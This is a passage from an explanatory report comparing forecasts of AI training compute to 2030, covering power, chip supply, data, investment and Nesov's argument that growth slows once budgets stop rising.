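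Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, which would allow training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The bottom of the power range is close to Amazon's 960-megawatt nuclear power contract in Pennsylvania, and the top comes from reports of plans by OpenAI and Microsoft. A single site was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts, because that would approach the projected demand of all data centres in Northern Virginia combined, the largest hub in the United States.

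Developers can exceed the limits of one site by splitting a run between several. Chips process training examples in batches and combine their results before starting the next batch, so sites can work on separate parts of a batch and exchange only the results. Signals would take about 0.11 seconds per batch to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Sending all the results takes longer, but Epoch AI calculated that the links likely to be available by 2030 would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

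To estimate the power available for such a run, Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty in all these numbers, Epoch AI estimated a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

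Chip production depended mainly on making the fast memory that AI chips use and packaging it together with the processors. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30 to 100% a year. In its median projection, a developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, five times as many as a 2e29 FLOP training run would need.

The estimate for data began with the roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, about 30 times the largest known training set. The usual rule is to increase model size and data in proportion, so a developer with 30 times the data would train a model 30 times as large, using 900 times the compute. Images and video extend the supply further, though nobody knows how useful a second of video is for training compared with a sentence. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate, because the evidence for it was still mixed.

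Communication delay within a data centre sets a more distant limit. Data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and each layer adds a delay while chips exchange results. Processing more data in each batch helps only up to a point, so a very large model could not get through enough batches in the time available.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
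| Power, several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Communication delay | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. The range for distributed power is hundredfold, from 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, but it is narrower when expressed as annual growth. Starting from 5e25 FLOP in 2024, reaching the low end by 2030 takes 2.7-fold growth a year, and reaching the high end takes almost sixfold. Training compute would therefore keep growing even at the low end, though more slowly.

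The power estimate was also deliberately cautious, since it assumed supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts then expected. Developers could pay for new power plants themselves. Epoch AI calculated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and that gas and solar plants take under two years to build. But transmission lines take about ten years, so money alone might not be enough. Forecasts of demand have risen since. Blanford's EPRI report, *Powering Intelligence*, projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, about 60% more than EPRI projected in 2024.

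### The 2025 forecasts

*AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion a year later. Epoch AI projected that, if current trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would take about 1e29 FLOP to train, on systems that cost around $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts. It was more confident than before that there would be enough data. Public text written by people might run out before 2030, but developers had begun training models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers, which turns a small amount of human data into much more training material.

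Epoch AI could now be right that training runs will reach 1e29 FLOP in 2030 even if growth falls well below its historical rate of four- to fivefold a year. If Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is right, threefold growth a year would be enough to reach 1e29. Four- to fivefold growth would give 3e29 to 8e29.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, and Epoch AI give a more detailed version of the power figure in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). They start from the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute and divide out two trends that reduce the power needed. Chips have been getting 26 to 40% more energy-efficient each year. Training runs have also been getting longer, which spreads the same work over more time, but Epoch AI expects growth in run length to slow to 10 to 20% a year because developers want to use new methods sooner.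 This calculation and a simple extrapolation of past power use together suggest that the power drawn by the largest run will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

This estimate of power demand assumes that compute will keep growing, so it cannot be evidence for that growth, and Epoch AI says that it did not model supply limits in detail. The estimate is useful for comparison with the 2024 analysis, which estimated supply separately. The range of 4 to 16 gigawatts falls within the 2 to 45 gigawatts that a distributed run might obtain, but most of it exceeds the 5 gigawatts expected of the largest single campus. If training runs reach their maximum length sooner than expected, compute may grow more slowly instead of power growing faster to compensate.

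A third extrapolation uses data on the supercomputers themselves. Pilz and colleagues used automated web searches, company announcements and existing lists to collect public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

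The speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing roughly equally. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power twofold. The following projection applies those rates to xAI's Colossus, the largest system in March 2025.

| Date | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 300 megawatts | $7 billion |
| June 2027 | 500,000 | 1 gigawatt | $25 billion |
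| June 2028 | 800,000 | 2 gigawatts | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 million | 9 gigawatts | $200 billion |

The building would add about $90 billion to the 2030 figure. The system would peak at 2e22 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation for 3.5 months, it would do about 7e28 FLOP, or 1.5e29 with 8-bit numbers, which is close to Epoch AI's 1e29.

Pilz and colleagues think developers could get the chips and the money. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production by 2030, and Microsoft was already planning to spend $80 billion in 2025 and Amazon $100 billion. They are more doubtful about power, since the 9 gigawatts required is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses nearly as much. They expect developers to spread training runs over several sites.

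Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the speed of the machines has grown 2.5-fold. Company-owned systems grew faster, at about threefold a year once the move to lower-precision arithmetic is included, and the rest of the difference came from runs lasting 1.4 times as long each year. If runs kept lengthening at that rate, the largest would take 16 months by 2030, which Pilz and colleagues consider longer than is worthwhile. If run length levels off, their trend supports growth in training compute of about threefold a year, which would still be enough to reach 1e29 from Nesov's figure for 2026.

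Construction plans give some support for the first half of the extrapolation. The trend implies a system of 3 million H100-equivalents in June 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

### Forecasting from the chip supply

In his compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, Romeo Dean first estimated chip production and then worked out how much computing would be available for training runs. He expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He attributed a 1.35-fold annual increase to better chip design and a 1.65-fold increase to greater chip output. Like Epoch AI, he identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. He expected manufacturers to double their capacity for both each year, but thought newer chips would be harder to make,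 which would reduce the gain in output.

Dean expected the leading AI company to increase its share of the world's computing by about 1.5-fold a year, to between 15 and 20% by the end of 2027. Combined with the growth in supply, this would give the company 3.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. Its share can rise because other users still have most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier.

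The last step divides the company's computing between training and everything else. For April 2026 to March 2027, Dean assumed a world stock of 38 million H100-equivalents, a 14% share for the leading company, and 36% of that share used for training. The resulting 1.9 million H100-equivalents would do about 2e28 FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. This is closer to a company's total training compute for the year, most of it post-training, than to the compute of one conventional run.

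Dean describes the forecasts of production and distribution as uncertain but informed, and the division of computing between uses as a best guess. That division also depends on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over much of the research at the leading company during 2027. Training's share of computing then falls to 20%, while experiments take 35%. A reader who rejects the scenario can still use the production and distribution forecasts.

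Supply may not keep growing at that rate for the rest of the decade. Dean expected growth in chip output to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when AI chips would start to strain the factories that make the processors themselves. Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on Dean's forecast and also projects a slowdown, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031. It estimates that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031, compared with an earlier projection of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

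Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, are in short supply, but about 700 should exist by 2031. If they were used only for AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts, and half of that capacity would cover the forecast.

Even the slower forecast leaves plenty of room for a training run of 1e29 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 3.5 months of training, that run would take about 14 million H100-equivalents. At Abilene's ratio of computing to site power, 370 gigawatts would power about 300 million, so the run would need less than 5% of the world's supply. AI capacity is also starting from a higher level than earlier forecasts suggested. Europe 2031 puts worldwide capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, which was Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 for the United States alone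 in 2030.

### Whether anyone would pay for it

Even if these calculations are right, the runs might never happen, because a company that could build a $200 billion training system might choose not to. Epoch AI acknowledged this in 2024, when it estimated that the system for a 2e29 run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left investment decisions outside the scope of its analysis. *AI in 2030* names investment as the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI wrote that if progress in capabilities stalled, companies might cut back on training and concentrate on selling their existing models.

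The main reply to doubts about funding is that revenue has been growing about as fast as costs. In 2025, the leading developers' revenues were growing two- to threefold a year, while the cost of training frontier models was growing about 2.5-fold. At that rate, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Investors would not have to risk the full sum on an untested market, because they could judge from each generation's sales whether the next was worth building. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that a model such as GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year would be the sort of evidence that persuades investors.

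This makes continued investment plausible, but it relies on an extrapolation of revenue to support an extrapolation of spending. Revenue and spending could slow together, for instance if customers found less use for new models than developers hoped. Training costs may also outgrow revenue, since the 3.5-fold annual growth in costs that Epoch AI now reports is faster than the revenue growth it assumed in 2025.

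Epoch AI also argues that, because employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, a system that could replace even a modest part of it would justify trillions of dollars of investment. *AI in 2030* gives a less extreme calculation, in which AI doubles output on half of the tasks that people can do remotely and so raises gross domestic product by 7 to 10%. Investors who expect such gains can pay for hardware years before the gains arrive. But if competition forces prices down, most of the value could go to customers rather than to the companies that train the models.

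Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) compares three levels of spending on hardware for the largest training run of 2030, to show how much depends on investors. In the median scenario, the existing trend continues and spending reaches $200 billion. It reaches $1 trillion if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. In the conservative scenario, progress disappoints, developers finish the systems already under construction, and spending levels off at $30 billion. With the same chips and the same length of run, $30 billion would buy about a seventh of the compute in the median scenario. By Epoch AI's breakdown, hardware accounts for about $21 billion of the Abilene site's $31.2 billion cost, so the largest training system of 2030 in the conservative scenario would cost only about 40% more than one that OpenAI can already use.

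## The case that growth slows when spending stops rising

Training compute has grown because companies have spent more on each training system and because each dollar has bought more computing. If budgets stopped rising, each dollar would probably keep buying more, but that improvement accounts for only about 30% of past growth. In *Slowdown After 2028*, the 2025 post that contains the Abilene estimate, Vladimir Nesov argues that unless AI becomes "a transformative commercial success" by about 2029, developers will not be able to keep raising their budgets, and the largest training runs will grow much more slowly. If AI earned enough to pay for ever larger systems, growth might not slow at all.

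### Separating budgets from price-performance

Nesov starts with the peak speeds of three generations of training system. GPT-4's system had 7.2e18 FLOP/s in 2022, the 100,000-H100 systems of 2024 had 1e20, and Abilene was to have 1.1e21 in 2026. That is about 160-fold growth in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion each and Abilene $22–28 billion, so the cost of a leading system rose 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, while price-performance improved 1.42-fold a year. Together, these rates give 3.3-fold annual growth in speed, a little below the four-year average of 3.55 because speed grew more slowly in those two years than in the previous two. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets account for about 70% of the growth.

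The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers imply a similar split, with spending accounting for 70 to 75% of the growth in speed. Spending's share could be higher for the latest generation. Replacing Nesov's estimate for Abilene with Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion puts that share at about 84% of growth since 2024, and implies that price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year.

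If budgets kept growing 2.35-fold a year, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered "borderline plausible". By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, and Nesov thought nobody would pay this unless AI had become much more capable. (Nesov revised these numbers in 2026.) The 2028 system would have a peak speed of 1.5e22 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times that of GPT-4's training system, and could do about 5e28 FLOP in a 3.5-month run.

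If developers build the $140 billion systems and then stop raising their budgets, the speed of the largest system would still grow, but only 1.4-fold a year. It would double about every two years instead of every six or seven months. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 to 23 years, until about 2050.

In the comments on the post, Nesov describes a steady state in which one AI company spends $200 billion every two years on 5 gigawatts of data centres, with $140 billion of that going to computing hardware. The company might slowly reach 10 gigawatts during the 2030s, because it could put new chips into existing buildings instead of paying for new ones.

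Nesov expects budgets to level off because the market is limited. Judging by today's technology giants, Nesov estimates that a company can earn around $100 billion a year from something mildly useful to everyone in the world. The winning AI companies might earn about that much unless AI gets much better, in which case they could compete for part of the tens of trillions of dollars that employers spend on labour, and budgets could keep rising. One commenter objected that nobody can estimate the size of this market in advance, but investors can see what their last investment earned before they make the next. On that view, anyone forecasting compute should forecast revenue too.

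Bengio and colleagues similarly write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies may sharply reduce their investments if these fail to generate revenue, and that the fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow substantially. They estimate the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and of a next-generation run at $1–10 billion. Nesov's figures are much larger because they cover the cost of building a system rather than using it for one run.

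The slowdown could also begin before 2028. Staying on Nesov's trend would require a system with 1.5e22 FLOP/s, equivalent to 15 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028 and OpenAI's Shackelford County site late that year would each provide only about a quarter of this, so a developer would have to connect several such sites. Nesov said in 2025 that there was too little talk of 5-gigawatt sites to be confident of seeing one in 2028, and thought 2 gigawatts more likely.

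Nesov also expects a second 2,000-fold increase to improve models less than the first, because developers will have used up the available text. Many recent models are sparse, using only a fraction of their weights for each token. They need less compute to reach a given quality, but more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens for each weight in use, so a run of 5e28 FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed training sets contained about 40 trillion. Repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times might help somewhat, but Nesov thinks developers would be more likely to use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

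### The reply from chip supply

The main challenge in the comments came from the commenter who forecasts compute from chip production. This commenter estimated that compute would grow 3.4-fold a year to 2028, which was close to Nesov's estimate. The commenter's figure combined the same three sources of growth as AI 2027: better chips, greater chip output and a rising share of chips used in a single training run. Nesov and the commenter disagreed about growth after 2028.

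The commenter expected all three sources of growth to weaken. AI chips were using only 5 to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so output could at first grow quickly by taking over spare capacity, but later growth would depend on building new factories. The commenter expected output to grow 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.65-fold, chips to improve 1.2-fold instead of 1.35-fold, and the share of chips used in one run to stop rising, for total growth of 1.56-fold a year. Growth as slow as Nesov's 1.4-fold would require chip improvement to fall to 1.16-fold a year even if output grew only 1.2-fold, which the commenter thought too pessimistic.

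Over five years, growth of 1.4-fold a year gives a 5.4-fold increase, and growth of 1.56-fold a year gives a 9.2-fold increase. At the old rate of 3.55-fold a year, the increase would be about 560-fold. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore small compared with the slowdown they both predict.

The commenter suggested that profit margins might explain part of the gap. Nvidia charges much more for its chips than they cost to make, and if demand levelled off, competition could force it to lower its prices. A fixed budget would then buy more chips. Another commenter thought this could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60%.

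Nesov replied that this could happen only once, and estimated the most it could save. A large H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server. If 90% of the server's price were profit, removing that profit would save about $30,000, or 62% of the total. The same budget would then buy roughly 2.5 times as much computing, equal to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. In a later comment, Nesov put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, which would reduce the gain to about ten months of growth. If prices fell before 2030, the last systems built during the boom would be larger and the slowdown afterwards would be sharper.

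Nesov accepted that budgets would probably not stay flat for two decades, and used the dot-com boom to estimate their growth. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI budgets grow similarly, the biggest companies of 2050 could spend about $420 billion a year, enough to pay for an $840 billion training system over two years. That is six times the 2028 figure and would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by about five years, to 2045.

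With that change, the two forecasts are nearly the same. Nesov's forecast has budgets rising 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, or about 1.55-fold combined, and the commenter's remains at 1.56-fold. In both, growth is about three times slower than in 2022 to 2028. Nesov did not expect smooth growth, however, and predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", followed by faster growth from a lower level of investment. Nesov also doubted that the world's chip output is a good guide to what a single company can afford.

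The table compares these forecasts with two that apply Nesov's reasoning to growth rates from the previous section, assuming that budgets level off completely.

| Source of the rates | Annual growth while budgets rise | Annual growth afterwards | Years for a further 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's post | 3.55-fold | 1.4-fold | 23 |
| Commenter's chip-supply estimate | 3.4-fold | 1.56-fold | 17 |
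| Nesov's estimate with slowly rising budgets | 3.55-fold | 1.55-fold | 17 |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 29 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 5.2-fold | 1.49-fold | 19 |

All of these forecasts assume that chips keep improving after the boom. Another commenter questioned this, arguing that chip companies fund research from sales, so research spending would level off if sales did. Nesov replied that price-performance has kept to its trend for decades, though people could seldom predict what would sustain it. If price-performance improved more slowly than that trend, growth would be slower than in any of the forecasts in the table.

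Nesov's rates also assume that every training run lasts 3.5 months, so they describe growth in the speed of the system and leave out growth from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects developers to gain little from runs longer than about nine months. The trend would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029, so this source of growth could end at about the same time as the growth in budgets. But developers whose runs are still short when budgets level off could lengthen them. Going from 3.5 to nine months would multiply training compute by 2.6, equal to almost three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

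### The limit on developers' share of world compute

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a developer with plenty of money could still run into a limit on how much computing there is to buy. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more per watt, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. The world's stock of AI computing only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock because others were using most of the chips for tasks such as recommending posts, generating images and running models from smaller developers.

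In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. The table divides these figures by Epoch's two estimates of the world's operating stock, which are based on different assumptions about how long new chips take to install.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
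| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | 38% | 51% |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. OpenAI and Anthropic together had between 18% and 24% of the world's operating AI compute.

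Epoch AI's example starts with these two companies using 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually. Epoch AI rounds this to a doubling in 2.5 years and about 80% within five. The unrounded share after five years is 84%, and it would pass 100% in the sixth, so the pattern cannot last that long. If all five developers grew this fast from a combined 38%, they would be using all the world's AI compute in less than three and a half years.

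From then on, the developers' computing could grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its output every year. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so capital expenditure would have to roughly triple every year. In 2025, new computing capacity grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose about 70%, which suggests that a dollar bought 1.6 times as much computing as the year before. Even at that rate of improvement, spending would have to rise 2.5-fold a year.

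Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach more than $6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically, and Nesov makes a similar exception.

Developers still appear to be increasing their share, according to figures from later in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the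 world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and OpenAI's and Anthropic's grew fourfold, their combined share would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years instead of five.

Developers could find it expensive to increase their share of the world's capacity long before it reaches 100%. Other customers hold much of that capacity under long-term contracts, and a developer that wants it has to outbid them or buy them out. Anthropic rented the whole Colossus 1 site from a competitor. Epoch AI reports that hourly prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, and names OpenAI's and Anthropic's demand as the likely cause.

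If spending stopped rising, growth in the total stock would slow more gradually than growth in the largest training system, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already had. If the stock had been tripling each year before spending levelled off, and price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, provided companies kept their old chips running. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Training compute could also grow faster than the stock for a while if a developer devoted a larger share of its computing to its largest run.

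### Longer waits between investments

Spending could slow even before it reaches a limit of either kind. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will not risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once on uncertain returns. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. They have to wait longer for that information as the investments get larger.

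Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. A developer can rent chips worth up to about $30 million almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a data centre with $3 billion of computing takes one to two years. Around $300 billion of computing would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing in 2025, and its spending had grown 2.2-fold in a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lengthening delays to push that back to around 2035.

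The estimate assumes that investors will wait for sales figures, which they may not do. Better tests of a model's economic value could persuade them earlier, and companies can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did at Colossus. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be smaller than it had estimated. So far, spending growth has sped up, with OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripling in 2026. This doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because the longest delays would come with investments several times larger. Epoch AI also expected training compute to keep growing fivefold for one or two years after the slowdown began, as developers shifted more of their compute to training.

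### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress in AI capabilities. They measure capabilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

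For compute, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, using its nonprofit tax filings and data from Epoch AI. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to partly guess which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how efficiently it used them. On a logarithmic scale, both compute and time horizon rose in nearly straight lines, with almost the same slope.

Their model explains this with two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve those algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then

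growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon. A slowdown has two effects in this model, because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and also discover better algorithms more slowly.

The relationship has to hold for training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%, and a straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the data well. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only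 two families.

For future compute, they took OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. They converted it to FLOP as in their online tool and assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. OpenAI's models would reach a one-month time horizon with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on trend. The delay is longer because models are further from that milestone when the slowdown begins, so more of the progress towards it happens at the slower rate.

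Results from the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest that returns to compute may diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Including human researchers in the model made little difference. If compute growth halved while OpenAI kept hiring at its recent rate, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

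The forecast dates already look too late. By November 2026, METR had found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If they grew in fixed proportion to compute, OpenAI's compute would also have grown about tenfold a year, but estimates of growth in its spending and capacity are well below that. Something other than compute growth has contributed to recent progress, which weakens the case for a constant c. Faster progress also means that models may pass some milestones before any slowdown begins, in which case the slowdown would not delay those milestones.

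Progress might also take longer to respond to a compute slowdown than the model implies. In Whitfill and colleagues' calculation, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth within months. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a much longer lag, because developers take time to learn how to use very large training systems and can still find improvements with the computing they have. This commenter thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

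The most contested assumption is that better algorithms depend on more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If AI researchers could get much more out of a fixed amount of compute, capabilities might keep advancing quickly even while the largest training runs grew only 1.4- or 1.5-fold a year.

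## The case that investment beyond existing contracts cannot yet be known

Forecasters who expect growth to last until 2030 and those who expect a slowdown must both make assumptions about how much companies will spend in 2028 and 2029. A third position is that nobody can know this yet, because the companies have not decided. On this view, contracts and building sites are a reasonable guide to training compute for the next one to three years, but any figure for later years is a guess about decisions that will depend on future revenue and AI capabilities.

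### The steps of the argument

The near term is easier to forecast because hardware arrives slowly. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024, but companies only built gigawatt-scale systems of them in 2026. Factories and construction crews have limited capacity, so making and installing most of a new design can take up to two years. Nvidia has announced a much larger rack, the Rubin Ultra NVL576, for 2027, and Nesov expects most of these to be running only in 2029, or perhaps late 2028. A developer that suddenly became much richer in 2027 could outbid others for chips, but most of its extra money would arrive too late to affect what anyone could train that year.

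In a 2025 comment on LessWrong, Nesov used this reasoning to estimate the maximum size of future training runs. With 16-bit arithmetic, the largest run of late 2026 would use at most 1e28 FLOP, on 2 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. A run of late 2027 was very unlikely to exceed 1e28 FLOP if the developer had 1 gigawatt of the next generation of chips, or 4e28 FLOP if it had 4 gigawatts. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 2026 limit was 2e28 FLOP, about 15 times Nesov's later estimate for the largest models of that year. Planned hardware therefore gives an upper limit on training compute, but developers can stay well below it.

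The ceiling for 2030 depends on orders that companies will mostly place in 2028 and 2029. They will place those orders knowing what their models at the time earn. Those earnings depend on what the models can do, which developers cannot be sure of before training them. Some contracts run past 2030, and Anthropic's extend to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). But companies can add to their contracts or renegotiate them, and nobody has yet chosen the size of the largest training system of 2030, so even a complete list of existing contracts would not give it.

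Nesov put the argument most clearly in another 2025 comment, which tied investment to the arrival of "reliable agents", AI systems dependable enough to automate AI research. If they appeared in 2026 or 2027, revenue and investment would rise sharply. If they took at least a few years longer, spending would stall for several years at around $100 billion per training system. Nesov thought it was "not currently knowable" which would happen, and did not expect the leading AI companies to have evidence that could settle it either.

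That last claim applies to insiders as well as outsiders. An OpenAI employee could look up how many chips the company had on order, but not how well a training method would work at an untried scale. Nesov was likewise most uncertain about what would happen when developers did much more training on problems with checkable answers. Employees might have had early results, but could not have learned from them how much customers would pay for the finished models.

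Scenario writers could use the same public facts to describe opposite outcomes. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's investment surges. In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, the company's plan to buy billions of dollars' worth of data centres falls through, and its leaders debate whether they can still afford the next training run.

Events since then have answered part of Nesov's question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, driven largely by demand for coding and other agents. It is less settled whether AI can take over AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled the conditions under which AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without more researchers or training compute. For this to happen in their model, each one-point gain on an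 index of AI capabilities must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain has raised productivity by 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think this figure has been rising.

### Hidden facts and undecided ones

Some facts relevant to future training compute are hidden from outsiders, such as the price in a cloud contract, and others do not exist yet because they depend on decisions no one has made.

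| Quantity | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train GPT-5.5 | Hidden | A figure from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips | Hidden | A figure from Google |
| Price per chip-hour in a private cloud contract | Hidden | Publication of the contract |
| Share of a developer's 2027 capacity used for training | Undecided | Customer demand during 2027 |
| Cost of the largest training system of 2030 | Undecided | Revenue and capabilities in 2027–2029, then a decision to invest |

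Better disclosure would reveal the hidden facts. Because OpenAI has published its power capacity, Epoch AI knows more about its compute than about any other developer's. Google has published much less about DeepMind, and Epoch AI could not say in May 2026 whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. But even OpenAI's power figures presumably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute, and at most 50%.

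Cunningham and colleagues list further data that companies could publish at little risk, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help forecasters judge how quickly capabilities, and perhaps revenue, might grow, but forecasters could not determine from them how much a company will invest in 2029.

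Internal plans are a mixed case because they already exist but may not be carried out. OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would require 2.5-fold growth a year. Publishing the full plan would show what "low double-digit" means, but OpenAI could still change its mind or fail to raise the money.

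### Buying compute before demand is known

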